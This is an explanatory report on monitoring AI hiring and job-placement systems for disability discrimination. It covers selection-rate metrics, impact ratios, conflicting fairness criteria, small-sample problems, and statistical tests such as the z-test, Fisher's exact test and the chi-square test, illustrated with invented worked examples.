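# Monitoring AI hiring and job-placement systems for disability discrimination: metrics, statistical tests and alert thresholds

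## How hiring and placement systems choose people, and what a fairness monitor does

Employers and public employment services use software to sort job seekers. Some programs score the applications for a single vacancy. Placement systems, often run by public employment services, match job seekers to vacancies or employers. A fairness monitor is a separate program or staff procedure that tracks the software's output and warns someone when one group of candidates does markedly worse than another. Most published work on monitoring concerns race and sex. Disability poses different problems, and it is far from clear that a monitor can catch discrimination against disabled people in time to help them.

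About half of the public employment services in OECD countries use AI, most often to match job seekers with vacancies, according to the OECD's *A new dawn for public employment services*. In Europe, 63% of these services report using it to match or profile job seekers, according to The Brussels Times' *Rise in digital tools reshapes jobseeker services as EU labour markets evolve* (2026). Figures for private employers are rougher. One comes from a résumé company's survey of 1,000 US human resources staff, in which 73% said their organisation uses AI in hiring decisions (MyPerfectResume, *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*, 2026).

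### From application to job offer

Suppose, for example, that a bookkeeper with low vision, who magnifies her screen to read, applies to a large company. Her application goes into an applicant tracking system, the platform recruiters use to post vacancies, collect applications and evaluate candidates. *Recruitment AI has a Disability Problem* (Nugent and Scott-Parker, 2022) describes the tools she may encounter there. One is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to distinguish people from bots, which can classify her as a bot if she takes a few seconds too long. Next, a CV screener compares her wording and work history with the job description, or with the records of people who did well in the job before, few of whom are likely to have been disabled. A timed game or aptitude test may follow, and then a video interview in which software rates her words, voice and face.

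A chatbot may misread a dyslexic applicant's spelling, and facial analysis may misjudge someone with facial paralysis. The ACLU (2026), a US civil liberties group, has asked California's civil rights agency to investigate a test of how well applicants read facial expressions, arguing that it may screen out autistic applicants.

Each tool produces a score or a label, which the employer has to turn into a decision. An employer using a cut-off rejects everyone below a set score. One using a ranking advances a fixed number of applicants, such as the top twenty, however good the twenty-first is. The points the bookkeeper loses for working slowly on the test hurt her under a cut-off only if they put her below it, but in a ranking each lost point can move another applicant ahead of her.

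A recruiter then reviews the remaining candidates, interviews some of them and makes an offer. In principle the recruiter can correct the software's mistakes at this stage, but not for rejected candidates the recruiter never sees. O'Bannon, in *73% of Employers Say They Use AI in Hiring Decisions*, reports from the same résumé-company survey that 65% of hiring managers said AI rejects applicants before any human review. Nugent and Scott-Parker note that the software also judges candidates without the adjustments an employer would make after hiring them. For example, a visually impaired security expert may be the best person for a job, but only with the right assistive software.

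Losses multiply from stage to stage. If disabled candidates pass each of three stages at 90% of everyone else's rate, they get through all three at about 73% of everyone else's rate. A monitor that covers only one stage will detect only the drop to 90%.

A public employment service follows much the same steps, but with more parties involved. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited the job-matching service of Barcelona's city council, using about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy. An employer submits a vacancy, and an analyst at the agency translates it into filters and keywords. A commercial platform searches the candidate database and returns some profiles. The analyst picks a shortlist from them, and the employer interviews and decides. Nobody records the keywords, the people the search left out, or the analyst's reasons, and the agency does not systematically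 collect outcomes after the shortlist. The audit has results on sex, age and origin but none on disability, though these gaps in the record would hamper a disability monitor just as badly.

### Rates and ratios

A hypothetical case in Trewin's *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (2018) helps explain the basic definitions. A job attracts 1,000 applicants, 50 of them disabled. All of them take an online test, and software proposes 20 for interview. Five of the disabled applicants use a screen reader or magnifier and answer slowly because the test is not fully accessible.

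In this example, which uses invented numbers, the employer first applies a cut-off to the test scores, and 380 of the 950 non-disabled applicants and 18 of the 50 disabled applicants pass. A group's selection rate is the share of its candidates whom the system recommends or advances, so the rates are 40% for non-disabled applicants and 36% for disabled applicants. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the reference group, the group it is compared with. Here the reference group is the non-disabled applicants, so the impact ratio is 0.36 / 0.40 = 0.90. A ratio of 1 means equal rates.

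| Group | Applicants | Passed | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-disabled (reference group) | 950 | 380 | 40% | 1.00 |
| All disabled applicants | 50 | 18 | 36% | 0.90 |
| Disabled, no screen reader or magnifier | 45 | 18 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Disabled, with screen reader or magnifier | 5 | 0 | 0% | 0.00 |

The test shut out all five people who needed a screen reader or magnifier, while the other 45 people in the group did exactly as well as everyone else. The group's overall ratio was still 0.90, which clears the four-fifths rule, the US rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact. Trewin warns that a fairness test applied to a whole group may hide discrimination against part of it.

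Everyone in the example took the same test with the same time limit. A neutral rule like this can discriminate if it disproportionately excludes one group without justification, which lawyers call disparate impact. The employer may be able to justify the time limit if the job requires speed, so a low impact ratio is a reason to investigate but does not establish discrimination by itself. US disability law also has the narrower concept of a screen-out, which means rejecting a person because of a disability when that person could do the job, with accommodation if needed. A screen-out can happen to a single applicant without visibly changing any ratio.

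### Two kinds of comparison

Disabled applicants are a minority in private screening, and employers can identify only some of them. US law bars employers from asking applicants about disabilities, as Trewin points out, and many applicants do not disclose them. A monitor can therefore compare only those who have disclosed a disability with everyone else, including disabled applicants who have not disclosed. This blurs the comparison somewhat. The bigger problem is probably that the disclosed group is small and may not resemble the disabled applicants who did not disclose.

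In a placement service for disabled people, by contrast, every candidate has a documented disability. In Italy, for example, official medical commissions certify the disability and assess what work the person can still do. The monitor therefore has no non-disabled reference group and has to compare disability categories with each other, for instance by checking whether the system recommends people with psychiatric disabilities to employers as often as people with physical disabilities.

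Whoever calculates impact ratios must choose a reference category. Galdón-Clavell used the group with the best outcome, which is reasonable for two large groups such as men and women. But with several small disability categories, the highest rate may be partly due to luck, which would make every other category look worse than it should. Impact ratios would also be close to 1 for a service that found equally poor matches for clients in every category, so they would not reveal the problem.

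### Why disability is hard to group

The United Nations convention on disability rights covers people with long-term physical, mental, intellectual or sensory impairments that, together with various barriers, may hinder their full participation in society. National law can be just as broad. In *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness*, Binns and Kirkham (2021) list conditions that British courts and tribunals have accepted as disabilities, including spinal muscular atrophy, dyslexia, depression, schizophrenia, severe eczema and a peanut allergy. They say about 18% of the working-age population counts as disabled under the law.

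A monitor cannot track every condition separately, so it groups people into disability categories such as sensory, physical, intellectual and psychiatric. People in the same category can face different barriers. Blind and deaf applicants both fall under "sensory", but a test built on images excludes blind applicants, while an interview without captions excludes deaf applicants. The Department of Justice's *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Disability Discrimination in Hiring* gives the example of a US state agency that designs its hiring technology to be fair to blind applicants but may still break the law if it discriminates against applicants with autism or epilepsy. Finer categories would help, but each would contain very few people.

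Impairments also combine and change. Someone with hearing loss and depression can be counted in both categories, which makes both harder to interpret, or in a combined category with very few members. Many conditions come and go, so a label recorded at registration may be a poor guide to the person's condition on the day of the test. Even a stable impairment can have different effects in different settings. The bookkeeper is at a disadvantage in a timed test but possibly not in an untimed one. Under the UN's definition, disability results partly from barriers, which a database field that holds only a diagnosis doesn't record.

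Bennett and Keyes (2019), in *What is the Point of Fairness?*, observe that disabled people choose strategically whether and how to disclose their disability, which probably makes the data inconsistent even where someone has tried to collect it. Analysts who lack data on race can estimate it from surnames and addresses, with a known amount of error. But Wang (2025), in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, notes that other traits, including some forms of disability, are much less visible in the data.

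Wang argues more broadly that anyone who applies a method for measuring one kind of discrimination to another kind should explicitly justify doing so. Wang grants that fitting disability into an existing procedure for race may bring attention to a group that would otherwise get none. Still, a finding about women in a hiring pipeline applies to disabled applicants only by analogy, and the analogy is weakest where it depends on large groups and reliable labels.

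Disability also differs from race and sex in what fair treatment requires. An employer may have to treat two applicants differently by making a reasonable accommodation, which is a change to a job or hiring process that lets a disabled person take part on fair terms, such as an interview program that works with a screen reader. Binns and Kirkham cite *Archibald v Fife Council*, a 2004 case in which Britain's highest court held that disability law "necessarily entails an element of more favourable treatment". A monitor therefore cannot establish that software is fair by showing that it handled every file identically. Equal test scores may not mean the same thing if only one applicant had the extra time she needed. An applicant who gets a telephone interview instead of the automated one may have no score, and so be missing from the monitor's figures.

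### The four parts of a monitor

A fairness monitor needs a record of each person's group, a metric, a statistical test, and an alert that reaches someone responsible for acting on it, and each of these can fail separately. Kuznetsov, Melchiori and colleagues (2025), in *A Production-Ready Machine Learning System for Inclusive Employment*, promise all of them for an Italian matching system, including automated alerts for administrators.

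The records must show which group each candidate belongs to and who could have been selected. In Barcelona, 24% of the records lacked the candidate's gender, which is much easier to ask about than psychiatric history. Nobody kept a list of the people the platform's search passed over, so the selection rate for that stage cannot be calculated for any group.

The metric determines what the monitor compares and at which stage. The impact ratio can look acceptable for job offers but not for shortlisting. In a placement service, someone must also decide whether "selected" means being recommended to an employer, getting an interview, or getting a job that lasts.

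The test is meant to distinguish a real gap from chance, which is hard with small numbers. If Trewin's shortlist of 20 includes one of the 50 disabled applicants, both groups have a selection rate of 2% and the impact ratio is 1. If a non-disabled applicant takes that person's place, the ratio falls to 0. With two disabled applicants on the list, it is about 2.1. None of these results alone is strong evidence about the software.

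The monitor sends an alert when the metric or test statistic crosses a set value, called the alert threshold. An alert is useful only if the person who receives it can act on it, for example by suspending a hiring test, changing a filter or reopening rejected applications. Barcelona's agency could not see how its supplier's platform matched and ranked candidates, so its staff would have had to guess at the cause of even a well-founded alert. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* describes the same problem in private hiring, where employers often combine tools from several vendors, which makes the source of a bias hard to isolate.

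The main argument for continuous monitoring over occasional audits is that gaps can change between audits. In Barcelona the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to under 1.3 in 2022, without any documented retraining of the software or deliberate intervention. Galdón-Clavell concludes that an audit at either date would have measured a gap that was still changing. A disability gap could also grow or shrink over time, though the audit has no data on that. A weekly monitor could in principle detect such a change early. But a small group adds only a few cases each week, and the software keeps rejecting people while the monitor collects enough cases to distinguish a gap from chance. Whether the alert can come before most of that harm is done depends on the size of the gap, the number of disabled candidates the system handles, and how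 many false alarms the people in charge will tolerate.

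## Metrics: how a gap between disability groups is measured

The size of a gap depends on the metric and on which people the monitor counts. Consider a hypothetical placement service that works only with disabled people, in two regions. In one quarter, it handles 300 candidates with physical disabilities and 100 with psychiatric disabilities, and its software recommends some of them to employers. The larger group, candidates with physical disabilities, is the reference group.

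| Region | Physical | Psychiatric | Impact ratio | Rate difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 of 200 (60%) | 41 of 90 (46%) | 0.76 | −14 points | 0.56 |
| B | 30 of 100 (30%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 0.67 | −10 points | 0.58 |
| Both | 150 of 300 (50%) | 43 of 100 (43%) | 0.86 | −7 points | 0.75 |

For the service as a whole the impact ratio is 0.86, which clears the four-fifths rule. In each region taken separately it fails.

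### Why pooling changes the answer

The software recommends candidates in region A much more often than those in region B, and 90% of the candidates with psychiatric disabilities live in region A, compared with two-thirds of those with physical disabilities. This difference in location offsets about half of the disadvantage that psychiatric candidates face within each region. If the software had recommended them as often as physical candidates in the same region, it would have recommended 57 of them (54 in A and 3 in B) instead of 43.

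A more uneven regional mix would reverse the gap, an effect called Simpson's paradox. If two-thirds of the candidates with physical disabilities lived in region B and the regional rates stayed the same, their pooled rate would be 40%. Candidates with psychiatric disabilities, at 43%, would then seem to be favoured even though their rate was lower in both regions.

One remedy is to compare people within each region and then combine the results. *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairness monitor designed with the Spanish job platform InfoJobs. It recommends reporting two averages, one that weights each unit by its size and one that counts all units equally, because a large neutral unit can hide a group's disadvantage in several small ones. Here the average of the two regional impact ratios is 0.73 when weighted by number of candidates and 0.71 when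 unweighted, both well below the pooled 0.86.

The figures for region B are based on two people, and one more recommendation would make the ratio there exactly 1. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, distinguish the outcomes a monitor has observed from the underlying rate that produced them, just as a run of coin tosses is distinct from the coin's bias. All the metrics below describe observed outcomes exactly, but statistical tests are needed to draw conclusions about the software's underlying behaviour.

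### Ratios, differences and odds

Write r for a group's selection rate and r₀ for the reference group's. The impact ratio is r / r₀. Two other metrics use the same data:

rate difference = r − r₀

odds ratio = [r / (1 − r)] / [r₀ / (1 − r₀)]

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a 60% selection rate means odds of 1.5.

Which region looks worse depends on the metric. The impact ratio is worse in region B, but the rate difference is worse in region A, where more people miss out on a recommendation because of the gap. The odds ratio is slightly lower in A. If a service has only enough staff to investigate one region, its choice of metric will determine which one it investigates.

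The rate difference is easy to convert into a number of people. A gap of 14 points among 90 candidates is about 13 recommendations. But the difference is always small when both rates are small. If an employer advances 2% of non-disabled applicants and 0.5% of disabled applicants, the difference is only 1.5 points, although disabled applicants are a quarter as likely to advance. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023), a survey of the field, criticises the metric for this reason. The impact ratio can hide a gap when both rates are high. If 99% of one group and 90% of another pass an early screen, the ratio is 0.91, which looks acceptable, yet the second group is ten times as likely to fail. The odds ratio, about 0.09, reflects that gap, and it measures the same disparity whether the monitor counts passes or failures. However, people tend to misread it as a ratio of rates.

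Differences are easy to misread too. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) describes a hiring model that identifies 78% of qualified men and 57% of qualified women, and concludes that it identifies qualified women "21% less often". The gap is 21 percentage points, but the relative difference is 27%. A monitor that shows both selection rates alongside its chosen metric would avoid most of these confusions.

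### Counting only the qualified

A gap in selection rates may reflect a difference in qualifications. Equal opportunity, a criterion from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), therefore compares selection rates among qualified people only:

equal-opportunity rate = qualified people selected / all qualified people

It is difficult to decide who is qualified. He and colleagues found it unfeasible to label candidates by hand across many vacancies, and say platforms have to use matching scores instead, which can bring bias into the definition of "qualified". A placement system that gives psychiatric candidates low matching scores would classify many of them as unqualified. The monitor would then leave them out of the calculation and might find no gap.

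An alternative is to measure who does well in the job, for instance who is still there after six months. But job retention also depends on the employer. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* notes that disabled workers are among those more likely to face discrimination and harassment at work, which may shorten their tenure. A system that learns from tenure would then penalise disabled candidates for how employers treated previous disabled workers.

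Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, define scores as calibrated within groups if, in every group, 70% of the people who receive a score of 0.7 turn out to have the predicted property, and likewise for every other score. In a placement service, the property might be staying in a job for six months. Predictive parity, a simpler measure, requires only that the same share of recommended people succeed in each group.

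Calibration matters to employers because without it they would have reason to discount the scores of candidates with psychiatric disabilities. But checking it requires outcomes at every score level. If all 43 recommended psychiatric candidates found jobs and their scores fell into five bands, the monitor would have about nine people per band and would have to wait six months for the results.

### Why the metrics conflict

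A group's base rate is the share of its members who would succeed. When base rates differ, even a careful system cannot satisfy all of these metrics. In another invented example, 100 candidates with physical disabilities and 100 with psychiatric disabilities apply to a service, and we know who would stay six months if placed.

| | Physical | Psychiatric |
|---|---|---|
| Would stay (base rate) | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
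| Recommended | 40 | 24 |
| Recommended and would stay | 30 | 18 |
| Equal-opportunity rate | 60% | 60% |
| Recommended people who would stay | 75% | 75% |
| Selection rate | 40% | 24% |
| Recommended among those who would not stay | 20% | 8.6% |

Equal opportunity and predictive parity both hold here, but the impact ratio is 0.60. To equalise selection rates, the service would have to recommend 40 psychiatric candidates. For 75% of those 40 to stay, it would have to recommend all 30 psychiatric candidates who would stay, which would make its equal-opportunity rate 100% for the psychiatric group and 60% for the physical group. If it keeps the rate at 60% for both groups, only 18 of the 40 (45%) will stay, and employers will come to trust its recommendations of psychiatric candidates less.

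The last row of the table differs for a reason that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, expressed as an equation. Let p be the base rate, T the equal-opportunity rate, V the share of recommended people who succeed, and F the share of those who would not succeed whom the system recommends anyway. Then:

F = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − V) / V] × T

If T and V are the same in both groups but p differs, F must also differ. The selection rate is r = pT + (1 − p)F. If T and F are the same in both groups, the gap in selection rates equals the gap in base rates multiplied by (T − F). That gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or if T equals F, which means the system selects people who would fail at the same rate as people who would succeed.

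*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) gives a mortgage example of such a useless system. Among both younger and more experienced workers, a bank preselects 30% of the applicants who would repay and 30% of those who would not. Because all these rates are equal, the preselection is no better than a random draw.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result for scores. A score that is calibrated within each group cannot also have the same average in both groups among people who succeed and among people who do not, unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Even meeting these conditions approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) shows that when base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score satisfies any two of these three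 properties: equal selection rates at every cut-off, equal error rates at every cut-off, and the same meaning for each score in both groups. Much of this work grew out of a dispute about race and a score that US courts use to predict reoffending, but the algebra applies to any two groups, including disability categories.

Smola and Smola also prove that no finite list of criteria can certify fairness, because groups whose data differ at all will violate some further criterion. This is a good reason to distrust a vendor's claim that its product passed a set of fairness metrics. The result matters less for a monitor meant to find particular harms, since many of the further criteria would correspond to differences nobody cares about.

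For disability, the harder problem is probably the base rate. A real service learns only what happened to the people it placed. In the example, it could calculate the 75%, but not the base rates or the 60%, because nobody knows which of the rejected candidates would have stayed. And if psychiatric candidates leave sooner because employers refuse them flexible hours, the 30% is partly a result of those refusals, and reasonable accommodation could change it.

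Correcting the data does not necessarily solve this. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) describes Sariola and colleagues' analysis of data from a large experiment on age discrimination in hiring. Classifiers that looked unbiased after the researchers equalised base rates still had a disparity of 10 percentage points when tested on data with the biased labels corrected. Labels based on employers' past decisions about disabled applicants could mislead in the same way.

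### Rankings and individuals

Selection rates do not capture a candidate's position in a list. Suppose the software sends an employer ten names, two of them psychiatric candidates. All ten count as recommended, whether those two are at the top or at the bottom. Ranking exposure takes position into account by giving each place a weight for the attention recruiters pay to it:

group exposure = sum of the weights of the group's places / sum of all weights

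A common weight for place R is 1 / log₂(R + 1), which is 1 for the first place and 0.29 for the tenth. In a list of ten, two candidates at the top then get 36% of the attention and two at the bottom get 13%, though each pair makes up 20% of the list. The ranks are available immediately, but the weights are an assumption unless someone has studied how far down the list recruiters read. If most of them stop at the fifth name, 13% is too high.

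A cruder ranking measure compares a group's share of the top k places with its share of the whole pool. He et al. subtract one share from the other, while *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* gives a version that takes the logarithm of their ratio. Subtraction is safer for small disability categories, because the top k places will often include nobody from the group and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

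Individual fairness compares individuals rather than groups and requires that similar people get similar results. It is usually written |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ d(x, y), meaning that the difference between two candidates' scores must not exceed d, a measure of how different they are for the purposes of the job. Trewin points out that this is attractive for disability because a monitor can check it without knowing who is disabled, but she worries about the choice of d. If d includes the time taken on a test, a fast applicant and a slow applicant who uses a screen magnifier count as different, and the software may score them differently without violating the rule.

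Checks on individual decisions face a similar problem. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) looks for decisions that flip in a counterfactual version of the case, using data on sex and race. For disability, changing a database field from "disabled" to "not disabled" doesn't change other data that the disability affected, such as a slow test time. Individual fairness is also rare in practice, and *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* found only one article on it in the hiring literature. In interviews for *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), participants moved towards comparing groups when asked what they would need to judge a list of candidates.

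The metrics differ greatly in how long a monitor has to wait for them:

| Metric | Data needed | Earliest use |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio, rate difference, odds ratio | Disability category; everyone considered; everyone recommended | At once |
| Ranking exposure | Disability category; place in the list; attention weights | At once |
| Individual fairness | Scores; an agreed measure of similarity | At once, if the measure exists |
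| Equal opportunity | Disability category; recommendations; a label for "qualified" | At once with matching scores; months later with job retention |
| Calibration within groups | Disability category; scores; outcomes | Months later |

*Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* describes a hypothetical company that rejects the outcome-based metrics because information on candidates' fitness arrives long after the hiring decision. The company instead uses the impact ratio and also compares wages. A placement service has good reason to use a similar pair of measures, because it could recommend two groups equally often and still steer one of them towards worse jobs. It can later use retention data to check whether the early figures were misleading.

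### Reference groups and categories

Suppose the invented service also has 12 candidates with sensory disabilities and recommends nine of them, or 75%. If the category with the highest recommendation rate becomes the reference group, the physical category's impact ratio drops from 1 to 0.67 and the psychiatric category's from 0.86 to 0.57, even though neither category's recommendation rate has changed. If the monitor instead compares psychiatric candidates with all other candidates, the ratio is 0.84. This last comparison is more stable because 12 candidates have little effect on it, but it mixes groups that may face quite different barriers.

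The choice of benchmark can also change whether a group appears underrepresented. On the InfoJobs dashboard that He and colleagues describe, women made up 39.39% of the applicants for one vacancy, which was below the platform's average of 43.30% but above the 35.09% for comparable job titles. These figures concern sex, but a service monitoring disability gaps would also have to choose a benchmark, and its report should state which one it uses and why. Ideally the service would decide both before anyone sees the results.

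Separate categories can reveal a gap that a pooled figure hides, as with the screen-reader users in Trewin's example, but subdividing candidates quickly leaves few people in each group. Four disability categories, three education levels and ten regions make 120 cells, so 400 candidates would average between three and four per cell. He et al. therefore want monitors to state a minimum number of candidates and a margin of error for each figure. A minimum helps prevent monitors from mistaking noise for a gap, but they may then never report on the rarest disabilities.

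### People missing from the denominator

A selection rate depends on which applicants the monitor counts in the denominator. Suppose 1,000 non-disabled and 100 disabled applicants start an online test. Fifty of the non-disabled applicants give up, and half of the remaining 950 pass. Thirty of the disabled applicants give up because the test does not work with their software or they cannot get extra time, and half of the remaining 70 pass.

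Among people with a score, both groups have a pass rate of 50% and the impact ratio is 1. Among people who began the test, the rates are 47.5% and 35%, and the ratio is 0.74. The more people the test prevents from finishing, the more people the first calculation leaves out. An employer could improve its figures by making the test so inaccessible that only the disabled applicants least affected by it finish.

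A monitor can deal with this by counting everyone who began, or everyone invited, and reporting completion rates separately. Not every dropout is evidence of a barrier, since some people lose interest or find another job. But if disabled applicants drop out much more often than others at the same screen, someone should try that screen with a keyboard and a screen reader.

The monitor also has to know which dropouts were disabled, and that depends on when it asks about disability. In He and colleagues' design, an independent third party invites candidates to share sensitive data after they submit their applications, so that they feel less pressure. This has clear privacy advantages, but anyone who gave up before submitting is missing from the data, as are those who choose not to disclose. Nugent and Scott-Parker suggest that employers require suppliers to track the experience of disabled applicants,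 particularly those who asked for adjustments. That would help the monitor count people who took a different route, such as a telephone interview.

When the full candidate pool is unknown, as in the Barcelona agency's database search, a monitor can calculate only each group's share of the people selected. That share means little without an outside estimate of how many suitable candidates were in the group.

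The measured gap also depends on whether a monitor counts applications or people. InfoJobs processed about 1.78 million applications from 688,000 candidates in the first half of 2024, or 2.6 per candidate. If a monitor counts applications, a few people who apply for many jobs can dominate the results for a small disability category. Counting people avoids this, but then someone the system recommended once in 40 applications looks as successful as someone it recommended every time.

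### Adjusting for education and distance

One way to adjust a comparison is to divide candidates into strata, such as the regions in the first example, and compare only people within the same stratum. Chouldechova notes that analysts can apply any of the usual fairness criteria this way, by conditioning on further characteristics. When there are many characteristics, analysts often use regression instead. One model in *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* predicts the logarithm of a candidate's rank from skills, education and group membership. The coefficient on group membership is the gap that skills and education don't explain.

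Adjusting for a factor such as education can remove a gap as well as expose one. Suppose the software recommends 60% of candidates who have a diploma and 20% of those who do not, whatever their disability. If 70% of candidates with physical disabilities and 30% of those with psychiatric disabilities have diplomas, their selection rates are 48% and 32%. The overall impact ratio is then 0.67, but the ratio within each education level is 1.

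If the vacancies are for nurses, the figure adjusted for education is the better guide, because an employer cannot hire a nurse without the qualification. If they are for warehouse work that people learn in a week, the diploma rule itself excludes the psychiatric candidates, and adjusting for education hides this. Nugent and Scott-Parker observe that some disabled candidates appear less qualified because they were earlier denied education and employment. A diploma can therefore be a real requirement for one job and reflect past exclusion in another, and someone has to look at what the job involves to tell which, because no statistical procedure can.

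Region and distance need the same care. Software cannot recommend people for vacancies that do not exist, so comparing candidates within one labour market is a fair check of how it treats them. But comparing within regions leaves out that both categories do far worse in region B. If the service has put its inaccessible offices or weakest employer contacts there, everyone in the region is affected, and an impact ratio between categories will not show it.

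For a job 15 kilometres away, a distance filter may exclude a candidate who cannot drive because of epilepsy, while a driver with the same skills is recommended. A metric that adjusts for whether candidates can get to work may show no gap, even where home working would be a reasonable accommodation. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* reports that women tend to search for work in a smaller area and that people with a migration background are less likely to own a motor vehicle. It gives no comparable figures for disability, but the same mechanism seems very likely to affect disabled candidates.

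Adjusting for something the system produced, such as a matching score or an employability rating, is harder to defend. If the score is biased, comparing only people with equal scores hides that bias. A sensible practice is to publish the unadjusted gap first, then show how much each adjustment reduces it. If education accounts for most of a gap, the next step is to check whether the jobs need the education employers ask for.

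### Are disabled people too varied for group metrics?

Some critics think refining group metrics doesn't address the main problem, because disabled people differ too much from one another to fit any set of categories. Trewin considers it impractical to test every possible subgroup.

Jutta Treviranus, of Canada's Inclusive Design Research Centre, takes the argument further in University Affairs' *The tyranny of the average*. She writes that the systems used to monitor and certify ethical AI also rely on statistics, so they treat harm to people far from the average as insignificant or anecdotal. In her 2020 slides for We Count, she adds that disability "often results in n=1" and that small minorities cannot reach statistical significance. On this view, monitoring may itself cause harm, because an employer can answer a blind applicant's complaint with a chart showing that disabled applicants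 as a group are doing fine.

One option is to group applicants by the barrier they face. Applicants with low vision, dyslexia and a hand tremor have little in common medically, but a strict time limit may hurt all of them. Comparing applicants who asked for extra time with everyone else would put them in one group, probably larger than a group based on any single diagnosis. It would still miss applicants who needed extra time but were afraid to ask.

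Developers could also test the software directly. Trewin proposes running test cases that represent a broad set of disabled people through a system to see how it treats them. This works even for a disability that only one applicant in 10,000 has, and it can be done before the system rejects anyone. However, coverage depends on who designs the test cases, and simulated applicants will not reveal when real ones give up partway through the application.

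The critics are right that a small gap between disability groups does not prove a system fair, but their argument is much weaker when the gap is large. If a service recommends candidates with psychiatric disabilities far less often than candidates with physical disabilities in the same region, month after month, the variety within each category does not explain the gap. Candidates could not detect this pattern without group metrics, because each would know only that no employer had called.

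## Statistical tests on one batch of decisions

In the two-region example, the software recommended 50% of candidates with physical disabilities and 43% of candidates with psychiatric disabilities. Luck could produce a gap this large even if the software treated both groups alike. A statistical test starts from the assumption that both groups have the same underlying chance of a recommendation (the null hypothesis) and gives the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one under that assumption (the p-value). Analysts usually call a gap statistically significant if p is below 0.05. At this threshold, about one in 20 tests gives a false alarm when there is no true gap.

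Most standard tests assume that someone analyses a finished batch of decisions once. A monitor that tests every week will raise more false alarms unless it uses a sequential test.

### Comparing two groups

For two large groups, the simplest choice is the two-proportion z-test. Following the formulas in Penn State's *Normal Approximation Method Formulas*, an analyst pools both groups to estimate their common rate p, calculates how much the difference between them would vary by chance (its standard error, SE), and divides the observed difference by that:

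p = (150 + 43) / (300 + 100) = 0.4825

SE = √[p(1 − p)(1/300 + 1/100)] = 0.058

z = (0.50 − 0.43) / 0.058 = 1.21

A z beyond 1.96 in either direction means a p-value below 0.05. Here the p-value is about 0.225, so software that treated both groups equally would still produce a gap at least this large more than one time in five. This does not show that the software treated them equally. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true gaps compatible with the data, runs from 18 points against psychiatric candidates to 4 points in their favour.

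Testing Region A alone gives a z of 2.29 and a p-value of about 0.02. The sample is smaller than for the whole service, but the uneven mix of regions no longer hides part of the gap.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), which examines race in real hiring data, counts a disparity as adverse impact only if it is both practically significant and statistically significant (a z of at least 1.96). If "practically significant" means an impact ratio below four-fifths, region A meets both conditions and the pooled figures meet neither.

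Region B has only ten psychiatric candidates, two of whom the software recommended. The z-test relies on an approximation that is poor when counts are small. *Statistics decrypted* advises using Fisher's exact test instead when any expected count in a two-by-two table is below 5. The software recommended 32 of the 110 people in region B, so the expected count of recommended psychiatric candidates is 10 × 32/110, or 2.9.

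Fisher's test, which NIST's *FISHER EXACT TEST* describes as a test of independence for a two-way table, needs no such approximation. It keeps the number of recommendations fixed at 32 and counts every way of distributing them among the 110 people. The probability that exactly two go to psychiatric candidates is 0.25. The p-value is the sum of the probabilities of all results no more likely than this one, which is 0.72.

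Region B has too few candidates to support a firm conclusion. Even if the software had recommended none of the ten psychiatric candidates and the same 30 physical candidates, the p-value would have been 0.059, above the usual 0.05 limit. Fisher's test is conservative, meaning its real false-alarm rate is below the stated 5%. *Elucidating the Foundations of Statistical Inference with 2 x 2 Tables* attributes this mainly to the small number of possible results, which makes the p-value move in jumps. One remedy, the mid-p-value, counts only half the probability of the observed result. It would lower 0.059 to about 0.042, which the z-test also gives.

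*The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) lists Fisher's test and the chi-square test, which is equivalent to the z-test for two groups, as common choices in US disparate-impact cases, and notes that the two occasionally disagree. The monitor should therefore specify the test in advance, so that an employer can't pick the one that gives the result it prefers. The paper also rejects the four-fifths rule as a test statistic. In region B, the rule would flag an impact ratio of 0.67 that depends on two people.

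A monitor can also choose the test by group size. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) uses a variant of the z-test if at least 30 people in each group received each decision. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian method, which combines the counts with a weak starting assumption about the rates and gives a range of plausible gaps. With the paper's default assumption, the range for region B is from about 25 points worse for psychiatric candidates to more than 20 points better.

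Ferrara and colleagues also calculate the smallest group in which a result could establish discrimination. If a system rejects 50% of people overall, the gap for a group of ten is significant only if at least nine members are rejected. If it rejects 90%, even rejecting the whole group is significant only if the group has at least 35 members. Many private-sector vacancies have rejection rates above 90%, and few will attract 35 applicants who have disclosed the same type of disability.

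### Comparing several categories at once

The chi-square test can compare any number of disability categories. Suppose the monitor adds the 12 candidates with sensory disabilities, nine of whom the software recommended. The overall recommendation rate becomes 202 of 412, or 49%. Equal treatment would then imply about 147 recommendations for physical candidates, 49 for psychiatric candidates and 6 for sensory candidates. For each category's recommended and rejected candidates, the monitor squares the difference between the actual and expected count and divides it by the expected count. The sum is the test statistic:

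χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected = 4.8

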